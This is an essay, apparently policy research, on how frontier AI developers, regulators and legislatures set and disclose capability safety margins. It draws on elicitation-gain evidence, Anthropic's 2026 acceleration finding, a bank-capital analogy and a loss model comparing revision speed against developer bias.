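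Google DeepMind has used a margin based on time. Its first framework, in May 2024, defined early-warning tests that would flag a model if it might reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of testing. The company aimed to test after every 6x rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Versions from 2025 call the flag an "alert threshold" but omit those intervals and don't specify how wide the margin is.

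The alert has worked as intended at least once. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months and sped up its work on safeguards. Readers learned that the model was inside the margin, but they could not tell how wide the margin was or whether a wider margin would have triggered the alert one model earlier.

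Outside raters have found most frameworks too vague for this kind of check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for treating risk, which includes how a company allows for gains after training, was 21%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion in that group would have scored 54%. For risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the median was 17%, and matching the best of its peers would have earned a company only 39%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and without that definition nobody can judge whether a margin is wide enough.

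These scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, not how well it tests. A company could account carefully for later gains and still score badly because it never published its method. But the case for self-set margins depends on disclosure, so a poor disclosure score is a serious failing here.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) has simpler counts for the same twelve companies.

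| Element of the policy | Companies that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| How often to test | 9 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Two of the twelve companies, Magic and xAI, had capability thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation. All twelve had a way to change their policies. SaferAI found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and noted that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment.

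### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met one of its own thresholds before any of its models had measurably done so. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold in a year, so doubled progress would bring two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

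The policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" this doubling. Including expected progress has a similar effect to a margin, because the company can act before its measurements reach the threshold. The company had trouble defining the threshold, though, and revised it in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

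Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced what Anthropic disclosed next, mostly in the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | AI is speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | The company might notice a large acceleration only after it has happened |
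| 2 November | First amendment | That has happened before, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects |

Zinner points out that the last two rows don't contradict each other, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. According to the filing, expectations matter because much of the evidence is "derived from lagging indicators", so by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old.

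This is about the best example of a developer using knowledge that nobody else had. A regulator working from public test scores could hardly have made the same finding on 10 November. But outsiders could not check the finding. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The finding appeared in a document for investors, where US securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements.

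The August figure shows how much a margin matters. Using numbers in the private version of the risk report, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version learned only that the factor was below 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have told them more.

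With a margin of even 0.1, the trigger would have been 1.9 and the company would have had to act in August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

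A margin of 0.1 would still have been small next to the uncertainty in the measurements. METR later estimated that progress was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If the true figure can be one and a half times the central estimate, a company that wants to be confident of staying below 2 needs an estimate of about 1.3 or less, which is a margin of 0.7.

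METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of disclosure through a reviewer. METR had extensive access to private data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

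Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. A published forecast of how good next year's models will be, and why, would help rivals build them, and faster rivals would increase the risk the policy is meant to reduce. But the redacted material included forecasts for future models, which are the evidence needed to support a finding based on expectation. Readers can therefore compare conclusions but can't judge how well the evidence supports them. Four days before the filing, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published report that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report, so she had to take two of its main findings on trust.

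Anthropic's policy has a partial remedy. The company must get a full outside review if a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewer sees everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. It is unclear whether the November finding triggers this duty, because the duty applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model has not.

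### Banks that estimate their own risk

Developers save money by choosing a narrow margin, as banks do by reporting low risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that it absorbs losses before depositors do. The older rules set the amount using fixed weights for broad types of loan. From 2007, the international rules known as Basel II let German banks instead estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models, once the supervisor had approved them.

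On a typical €10 million loan to a company, the Basel formula requires about €920,000 of capital if the borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and about €740,000 if the chance is 1%. A bank that reports 1% when the truth is 2% therefore cuts the capital it must hold for that loan by a fifth.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined what German banks did with this freedom. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years the same bank used its own estimates to set capital for some loans and fixed weights for others. This let the economists compare the two groups of loans within one bank over the same period.

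Borrowers whose loans were assessed with the banks' own models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in an earlier version of the paper. These loans had higher default and loss rates than the loans with fixed weights, yet required less capital. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the official estimates. Banks that had more to gain from underreporting risk did so to a greater extent.

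The period included a financial crisis, which would have made even honest forecasts too low. But the crisis affected both groups of loans, and it doesn't explain the higher interest rates or why the error was larger where underestimating was more profitable.

Regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own models can lower its requirement. In 2017, the Basel Committee of bank supervisors agreed on an output floor, under which the total from a bank's models can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion, its own models can't lower the figure below €72.5 billion. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

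AI developers have much the same incentives as the German banks did. In both cases, the company with the private information profits from a low estimate, and outsiders find it hard to tell a biased estimate from an unlucky one. AI developers have more freedom than the banks did, because no supervisor has to approve their method before they use it.

This evidence is harder to apply to AI developers. A bank makes thousands of loans and soon learns which borrowers default, so researchers can detect an error of half a percentage point. A developer releases a handful of advanced models a year, and nobody can measure a catastrophe rate when no catastrophes have happened. Later gains in test scores are easier to observe. If a developer expected a gain of 5 points and the model gained 9, anyone who repeats the test will find out within months. Behn, Haselmann and Vig also had a comparison group of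 loans on which a low estimate saved the bank nothing. There is no similar group of AI models, so the study gives reason to expect that developers will set biased margins but doesn't measure the bias.

An output floor also needs a standard method to start from. Banking regulators already had fixed weights, but nobody has yet set a standard capability margin. Suppose a regulator or a standards body chose 10 points. A floor of 72.5% would let a developer with good evidence reduce its margin to 7.25 points, so duties would start at a score of 52.75. The model in the worked example first scored 52, so it would narrowly avoid those duties, even though it later reached 61. A floor would therefore reduce the damage from an optimistic estimate but not eliminate it.

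Supervisors can also test how differently banks treat the same facts. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same hypothetical loans. For the most extreme banks, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. An AI regulator could send every developer the same test results for one model and ask each to calculate a margin. If the answers ranged from 3 points to 14, the difference would come from the developers' methods.

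### What to disclose

A reader learns almost nothing from a description such as "an appropriate margin". A useful disclosure would have six parts and could fit on one page. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Unit | Points on a named test, with a threshold of 60 |
| Number | 10, so safeguards start at a score of 50 |
| Method | The largest gain on the company's own models in the past year, which was 9, plus 1 |
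| Elicitation effort | Four engineers for five weeks, with fine-tuning and 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Past errors | For the previous model, the company predicted a gain of 6 and recorded 9 |
| Reasons for changes | The company widened the margin from 7 after that error |

The elicitation effort matters as much as the size of the margin. Suppose the threshold is 60 points, and a developer's duties are triggered at that score minus its margin. A strong team can get 56 points from a model, and a weak team only 47. A developer with the weak team and a margin of 10 has no duties, because 47 is below its trigger of 50. A developer with the strong team and a margin of 5 does have duties, because 56 is above its trigger of 55. Someone who saw only the two margins would think the developer with the weak team was more careful.

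If developers gave reasons for changing their margins, outsiders could better tell whether a developer was adjusting its margin or backing away from it. Part of this is already law under SB 53, which requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires a change log that explains how and why the framework changed, but developers only have to give the full log to the AI Office.

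Most of the page would be of little use to a rival. Knowing that a company's margin is 10 points, or that its last forecast was 3 points too low, doesn't reveal how it trains its models. The details of an elicitation technique might, so a developer could show those only to a reviewer. Anthropic's practice of marking each redaction and briefly explaining it would also be worth copying, as would METR's right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted evidence.

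Developers have a reason to stay vague about their margins, because a precise promise exposes them to more legal risk. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that promises a margin of 10 points and applies one of 6 has plainly broken its promise. If it had promised only an "adequate" margin, it could argue that 6 was adequate. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring every large developer to publish a number.

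A developer's record of past errors could affect how wide a margin it must set. Since 1996, banks that use their own models for trading risk have had to compare each day's result with a loss the model predicted they would rarely exceed. Under the original rules, a bank multiplied its model's figure by at least 3 to get its capital requirement. If losses exceeded the predicted level on more than four days in about 250, the multiplier rose, reaching 4 after ten such days. A similar rule for AI could let developers choose their margins but require a wider one, perhaps by a third, from any developer whose models had repeatedly gained more capability than its margins allowed for. Developers would still make the first estimate but would have a reason not to make it too low.

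## How fast the evidence on elicitation gains changes

A rule that widens a developer's margin after repeated errors works only if somebody can measure the errors. Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies would all need records of how much models gained after their first tests. Few such records are public. They cover a small number of models, their estimates of the gains vary widely, and most describe models that developers have since replaced.

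### The estimates of 2023

In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute it would take to match the gains from various techniques. They relied entirely on results that other researchers had published. One of their cases was Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, then, the tools helped as much as increasing training compute at least 20-fold. Most of the techniques they examined gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase.

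| Technique | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for reasoning "step by step" | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times higher |
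| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher |
| Training on human instructions and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | Unchanged |

Every technique in the table produced at least one gain larger than the 6x buffer Anthropic had adopted three months earlier. The buffer may still have been large enough, because testers can apply known techniques during the test. But Davidson and colleagues expected more techniques to be invented, because several of those in the table had already replaced weaker versions. They also found that larger models often benefited more from the techniques.

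The figures were rough even when they were published. When extra training compute hardly improves a test score, almost any technique looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute, which may explain the 1,700-fold gain on one mathematics benchmark. For agents that browse the web or run code, the ratio may be meaningless, because no amount of training would let a model do those things without the software. Davidson and colleagues found a much smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they tried a different family of models. They also didn't know whether the gains from several techniques multiply, though they suspected not.

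They recommended tracking the gains over time, partly to help people design safety buffers. Nobody appears to have published such a series.

### Ordinary effort and the best effort

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made two forecasts for each of two tests, one assuming simple software around the model and the other assuming the best published setup. The researchers predicted how highly people would rate future models in a public chatbot ranking, then used that rating to predict test scores. They chose this method after checking six methods against the records of 38 older models.

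The predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were 54% with low elicitation effort and 87% with high effort, a difference of 33 points. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they were 55% and 66%, a difference of 11 points.

In the same forecasts, models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high effort and in January 2028 with low effort, 22 months later. On Cybench the delay was only six months, from December 2026 to June 2027. A rule-maker who measured the margin in months would therefore get very different results for bug-fixing and hacking.

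Apollo Research thought the difference on Cybench was probably smaller because little work had gone into improving scores on it. This is a serious problem for any rule based on recorded gains, because a regulator that saw a gain of 11 points on a hacking test might set a narrow margin even though the gain was small only because few people had tried to increase it.

Apollo Research's February 2025 forecast of a 33-point difference on SWE-bench Verified proved much too large within a year. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while the benchmark's maintainers got about 74% from the same model with a very simple agent. The high forecast was slightly too high and the low one was far too low. Apollo had warned that its method left out recent advances in letting models think for longer, which newer models did without special software.

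### Computing time and fine-tuning

Neither of those tests measures a dangerous capability directly, although hacking challenges come close. The UK's AI Security Institute has better evidence from the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Anterola and colleagues used for their proposed cyber floor. In March 2026 it reported how each of seven models released over the previous 18 months performed with different budgets of computing time.

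Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens per attempt and about 16 with 100 million. The operator needed only a larger token budget to get the extra six steps, with no new technique or special skill. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 11 steps with 100 million tokens, so the larger budget added slightly more steps than the three months of development between the two models.

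Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company measured how much a well-funded attacker could increase the models' capabilities by fine-tuning. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for strong safeguards.

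The most direct way to estimate a later gain is for the developer to try to produce it in advance. But the result covers one family of models and the training methods of mid-2025. Anyone who downloaded the weights can still apply methods invented later.

### One model, two scores

The widest recent contrast comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which makes the test, scored the same model with two harnesses (the software that passes information between the model and the test) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026.

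The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The other harness, which suits OpenAI's models, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The scores below are for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference in points |
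| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the model still scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with reasoning switched off. The best run on the adapted harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best run on the standard one. Better elicitation often costs more, as the 2023 table shows, but a rule-maker can't count on expense to keep outsiders from finding better setups.

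By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also notes that the perfect score required the adapted setup. The difference between the best scores on the two setups had fallen from 37 points to 30 in under three months. This is weak evidence that the effect of the harness is shrinking, because once the adapted setup scores 100%, any improvement on the standard one reduces the difference.

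These games test the general skill of working out unfamiliar rules, not a dangerous capability, so a 30-point difference on them doesn't imply a 30-point difference in helping someone make a weapon. ARC Prize also deliberately uses a minimal harness so that it can compare different companies' models fairly, while a safety tester wants the highest score a capable attacker could get. A standards body that maintained a common test would have to choose between these aims or, like ARC Prize, report both scores.

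Journalists confused the two scores almost at once. Constantin writes that many outlets, including her own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model. The 99.9% came from the adapted harness and the 7.8% from the standard one, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A regulator that pooled developers' records without checking the setups could make the same mistake and credit the model with a gain that came from the harness.

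### Tests that models have outgrown

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Independent teams in ARC Prize's yearly competition raised the winning score on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, from 24% to 91% in a year. Faisal reports that all the winning entries are open source and can run offline. Better models and better methods both contributed to the rise in the winning score, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

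OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws. The second result matters more for capability margins, because a model that gets every question right may be barely able to do so or capable of much more. If the danger point lies past the hardest question, no score on that test can show how close the model is. The test also can't measure an elicitation gain, because the score can't rise above 100%.

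METR tried to avoid this problem by using a unit with no upper limit. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes half the time. The available tasks still limit what can be measured. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper bound of 60 hours. The upper bound was so high because the model failed so few tasks that there was little evidence of where its ability ended.

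Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the tasks might become too easy for models before the experts finished. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

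Some developers have already had to replace test scores with judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier models couldn't automate AI research. The company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the work of an entry-level colleague, and they said it could not. A margin set in test points can't be applied to such a survey.

### Compute as a moving unit

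A margin set as a multiple of compute does not depend on a particular test, but the relation between compute and capability is changing too. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in a December 2026 post that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. These included models that advanced the state of the art, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the post as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training.

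The number is awkward for legislators because SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act use 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would apparently fall below that threshold. The statement doesn't cover every model, so the company's largest may well be above it, and the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ may cover many of the others. But a compute threshold that looked cautious in 2025 did not cover some of the most capable models a year later.

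The post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another possible unit, pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

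Models with almost the same loss can differ in capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site. The public index of Epoch AI, a research group, gives o1 a similar score and shows a gap of only 2.5 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which was released 14 months later. Reinforcement learning thus added far more than ordinary progress had in the preceding year, although the error ranges for the older models are wide.

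Whether such an increase counts as an elicitation gain depends on what counts as a new model. Fine-tuning during a test is elicitation, but a company releases the result of a long course of reinforcement learning under a new name. A regulator that counted the rise from GPT-4o to o1 as an elicitation gain would want a very wide margin, while one that treated o1 as a new model would test it afresh and not record the rise as a gain. A law that bases the margin on past gains would have to define "new model", or developers could narrow their margins by renaming their models.

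The measured speed of AI progress depends on the unit used. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability did not speed up by nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. A margin expressed in loss could therefore become several times too narrow or too wide relative to one expressed in test scores, even if nobody changed either margin.

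Compute multiples also depend on the size of the model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique worth a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and a factor of 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. Testers who measure a gain on small models might therefore greatly underestimate it for the large models a margin is meant to cover.

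A fixed multiple also lasts for less time when progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a developer uses up a 6x buffer in about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, the same buffer would last about five months.

### Growing, shrinking or erratic

The published evidence doesn't show whether elicitation gains are getting larger or smaller. Some of it suggests they shrink as developers build known techniques into their models. Models now reason step by step without being asked, so telling them to do so helps much less than it did in 2023. The difference between simple and elaborate software on SWE-bench Verified was also far smaller than Apollo Research had forecast.

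Other evidence points to growing elicitation gains. A model that can work productively for longer can gain more from a larger budget, and on the simulated network attack, a tenfold increase in budget raised the number of steps completed by more than half. Tools and harnesses may also matter more for tasks that take days, because these tasks require the model to retain more information.

The gains may instead come in jumps. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that this average combines separate events. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. If so, one company's records from 2024 would have been a poor guide to the other's upcoming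 gains. These figures describe successive models rather than later gains by the same model, but new methods could affect both just as unevenly.

The obvious study would retest a fixed set of unchanged models every three months with the best elicitation methods available at the time. If a model released in January had gained 4 points by April, 9 by July and 10 by October, a rule-maker could see both the size of the gain and how long it took. Anyone could run this study on models with published weights, and a regulator could require developers to keep older models available for it. The tests would have to be hard enough to leave room for scores to rise, and the results would still be of little use for predicting gains from techniques not yet invented.

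### The pace of change and the pace of revision

Without that study, the best available substitute is how much models change between revisions of a margin. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts the newer rate at about 10 times a year but expects it to slow again. The table uses both rates to show growth across successive models, not elicitation gains.

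| Who revises the margin, or the rule it would sit in | Stated interval | Growth in time horizon at the older rate | Growth at the newer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer, through risk reports like Anthropic's | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| A licensed verifier under the July FRONTIER Act | At least every 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| A regulator under the same bill | At least every year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
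| California's legislature, on its department's advice | Every year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| The drafters of the EU code | At least every 2 years | 11 times | 100 times |

The European Commission has no fixed schedule for updating the thresholds in the AI Act. The EU's code of practice for AI and the engineers' boiler code both have two-year revision cycles, but steel changes much less than AI in that time.

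These are the intervals between reviews, and changing the rules takes additional time. An ordinary California bill would add about a year after the department's recommendation, and a US regulator would need between 27 weeks and 32 months to finish a rule. On the simulated network attack, the best average doubled from 11 steps to 22 in the five months to April 2026. A developer or a verifier could have widened its margin in that time, but a US regulator would have finished several weeks too late even on the 27-week timetable.

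## When an outdated number does more harm than a biased decision-maker

A slow legislature may pass a margin that is right at the time and leave it in force after it goes out of date. A self-interested developer's margin may be only weeks old but too low from the start. A simple model lets us compare the two errors on the same scale.

### One measure for both errors

The right margin here means the one a well-informed, impartial rule-maker would choose today. The loss at any moment is the square of the gap between the right margin and the legal one. If the right margin is 14 points and the legal one is 10, the loss is 4², or 16. Squaring makes one gap of 8 points as bad as four gaps of 4, which suits a problem where small errors do little damage and large ones could be disastrous.

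Suppose a rule-maker gets the number right at the start and then leaves it alone for *T* years. (The letters here are new, and have nothing to do with those in the worked example.) Meanwhile the right margin moves in two ways. It drifts steadily by *g* points a year, so after *t* years the drift has opened a gap of *gt*, whose square is *g*²*t*². It also moves unpredictably, with a standard deviation of *s* points in a single year. These surprises partly cancel over time, so their variance grows in proportion to time and reaches *s*²*t* after *t* years. Since the surprises average zero, the two parts simply add:

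expected loss after *t* years = *g*²*t*² + *s*²*t*

To get the average over the whole period, replace *t*² with its average between 0 and *T*, which is *T*²/3, and *t* with its average, *T*/2:

average loss = *g*²*T*²/3 + *s*²*T*/2

Doubling the time between revisions quadruples the loss from drift but only doubles the loss from surprises.

Now suppose the decision-maker always sets the margin *b* points too narrow. Leaving the surprises aside, the gap after *t* years is *b* + *gt* if the right margin is rising and *b* − *gt* if it is falling. Squaring gives *b*² + *g*²*t*², plus 2*bgt* in one case and minus 2*bgt* in the other. If both directions are equally likely, those last terms cancel on average and the bias just adds its own square:

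average loss = *g*²*T*²/3 + *s*²*T*/2 + *b*²

An even chance is a reasonable starting point, because the published evidence doesn't show whether elicitation gains are growing or shrinking.

### Three invented decision-makers

Every input in the next table is invented. The correct margin drifts by 6 points a year, with random variation of 5 points. The example treats the statute as unbiased, which is generous to legislatures, since companies lobby them too.

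| | Years between revisions | Bias in points | Loss from drift | Loss from surprises | Loss from bias | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 4 | 0 | 192 | 50 | 0 | 242 |
| Regulator | 2 | 3 | 48 | 25 | 9 | 82 |
| Developer | 0.25 | 12 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 144 | 148 |

Taking square roots turns the losses back into points. The typical gap is about 16 points for the statute, 9 for the regulator and 12 for the developer.

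The statute is the best of the three at first, and the case against it rests on its third and fourth years. Its expected loss is 61 after one year, 194 after two and 676 after four, and more than half of the total falls in the final year.

The developer does worse than the regulator only because it is biased. Without bias its loss would be about 4, so the two tie when *b*² is about 78, a bias of about 8.8 points. A developer with less bias than that does better than this regulator. A developer does worse than the statute only if its bias is more than 15 points.

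These rankings depend heavily on how fast the right margin drifts. If it moved by less than about 4.3 points a year, the statute would do better than the developer with a bias of 12. If it didn't drift at all, the statute's loss would be 50 and the regulator's 34, and the argument for frequent revision would be much weaker.

A legislature can also deal with drift in advance. Suppose it correctly expects the right margin to rise by 6 points a year and writes that increase into the statute. This removes the loss from drift and leaves only the 50 from surprises, even if the statute isn't amended for four years. The regulator's 82 is well above that, and it understates the regulator's loss in this case. When the right margin is known to be rising, the regulator's bias and the drift act in the same direction, which adds *bgT*, or 36, and brings its loss to 118.

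But a regulator could build in the same increase, which would cut its loss to 34. The formula produces the improvement, whoever writes it, but only if the formula is right. If the legislature built in a rise of 6 points a year and the right margin instead fell by 6 points a year, the gap would widen by 12 points a year and the average loss would be 818, more than three times the average with a frozen number.

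### What happens when the assumptions change

Missing a dangerous model probably does more harm than burdening a harmless one, but the loss calculation weights both errors equally. If a margin that is too narrow counts three times as much as one that is too wide, the statute's total loss doubles to 484, because drift is equally likely in either direction and half the loss comes from each kind of error. The developer's total almost exactly triples, to about 444, because nearly all its errors are on the narrow side. The developer's loss is still slightly lower than the statute's, but it becomes higher once missed danger counts more than about 4.5 times as much. The regulator's loss is lower than both at any weight.

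Bias also varies, and its average understates the harm. If half of all developers have a bias of 4 points and half have a bias of 20, the average is still 12, but the average of the squares is 208 instead of 144. The same applies to a regulator whose bias changes with the government. If its margin is 11 points too narrow under one administration and 5 too wide under the next, its average bias is only 3, but its loss would be 146, about the same as the developer's.

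The first number may also be wrong. A random starting error with a typical size of 8 points adds 64 to anyone's loss, so the ranking doesn't change if all the bodies work from the same evidence. But developers usually have better evidence. If the developer's estimates were accurate apart from its bias, and the regulator's were typically off by more than about 8 points, the regulator would do worse than the developer. That is a strong reason to give a regulator access to test records before giving it power over the number.

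Disclosure might reduce the developer's bias, which would have to fall by only about a quarter, from 12 points to 8.8, for the developer to match the regulator. The German banks' record suggests that developers will have some bias, but nobody has measured how much of it disclosure would remove.

The model also leaves out the burden of revision. A developer that needs months to improve its security can't sensibly respond to a trigger that moves every quarter, so very frequent revision is worth less than the formula implies.

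### Freedom above a floor

A legislature can let the developer choose the margin within limits. The economist Bengt Holmström founded the theory of how much freedom to leave, in work from the late 1970s that led to *On the Theory of Delegation*. In the basic model, a principal such as a legislature can't see the facts that determine the right decision. An agent such as a developer can see them but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to be honest, so it chooses which decisions to permit, and the agent picks the one it likes best.

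Economists have since applied this set-up to private companies. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, applied it to regulating a monopolist that knows more than its regulator. Martellini and Menzio (2023), in *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, applied it to regulating a firm biased against some job applicants.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains the classic result for an agent that always wants a somewhat higher decision than the principal does. The principal should let the agent choose anything up to a cap if losses grow with the square of the error, the bias is constant and every value of the unknown fact is equally likely. AI developers want lower margins, so the equivalent rule for them is a floor.

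For example, suppose the right margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15 points, and only the developer knows what it is. A rule-maker would do best to fix the margin at 10. A developer whose bias leads it to set the margin 4 points too low would choose 11 when the right margin was 15, and 1 when it was 5.

The best floor for that developer is 9. It raises the developer's margin whenever the right margin is below 13, and 9 is the average of the values from 5 to 13, so it is the best single number for the cases where it applies. The inputs below are again invented.

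| Developer's bias | Best floor | Loss with a fixed margin of 10 | Loss with complete freedom | Loss with freedom above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |

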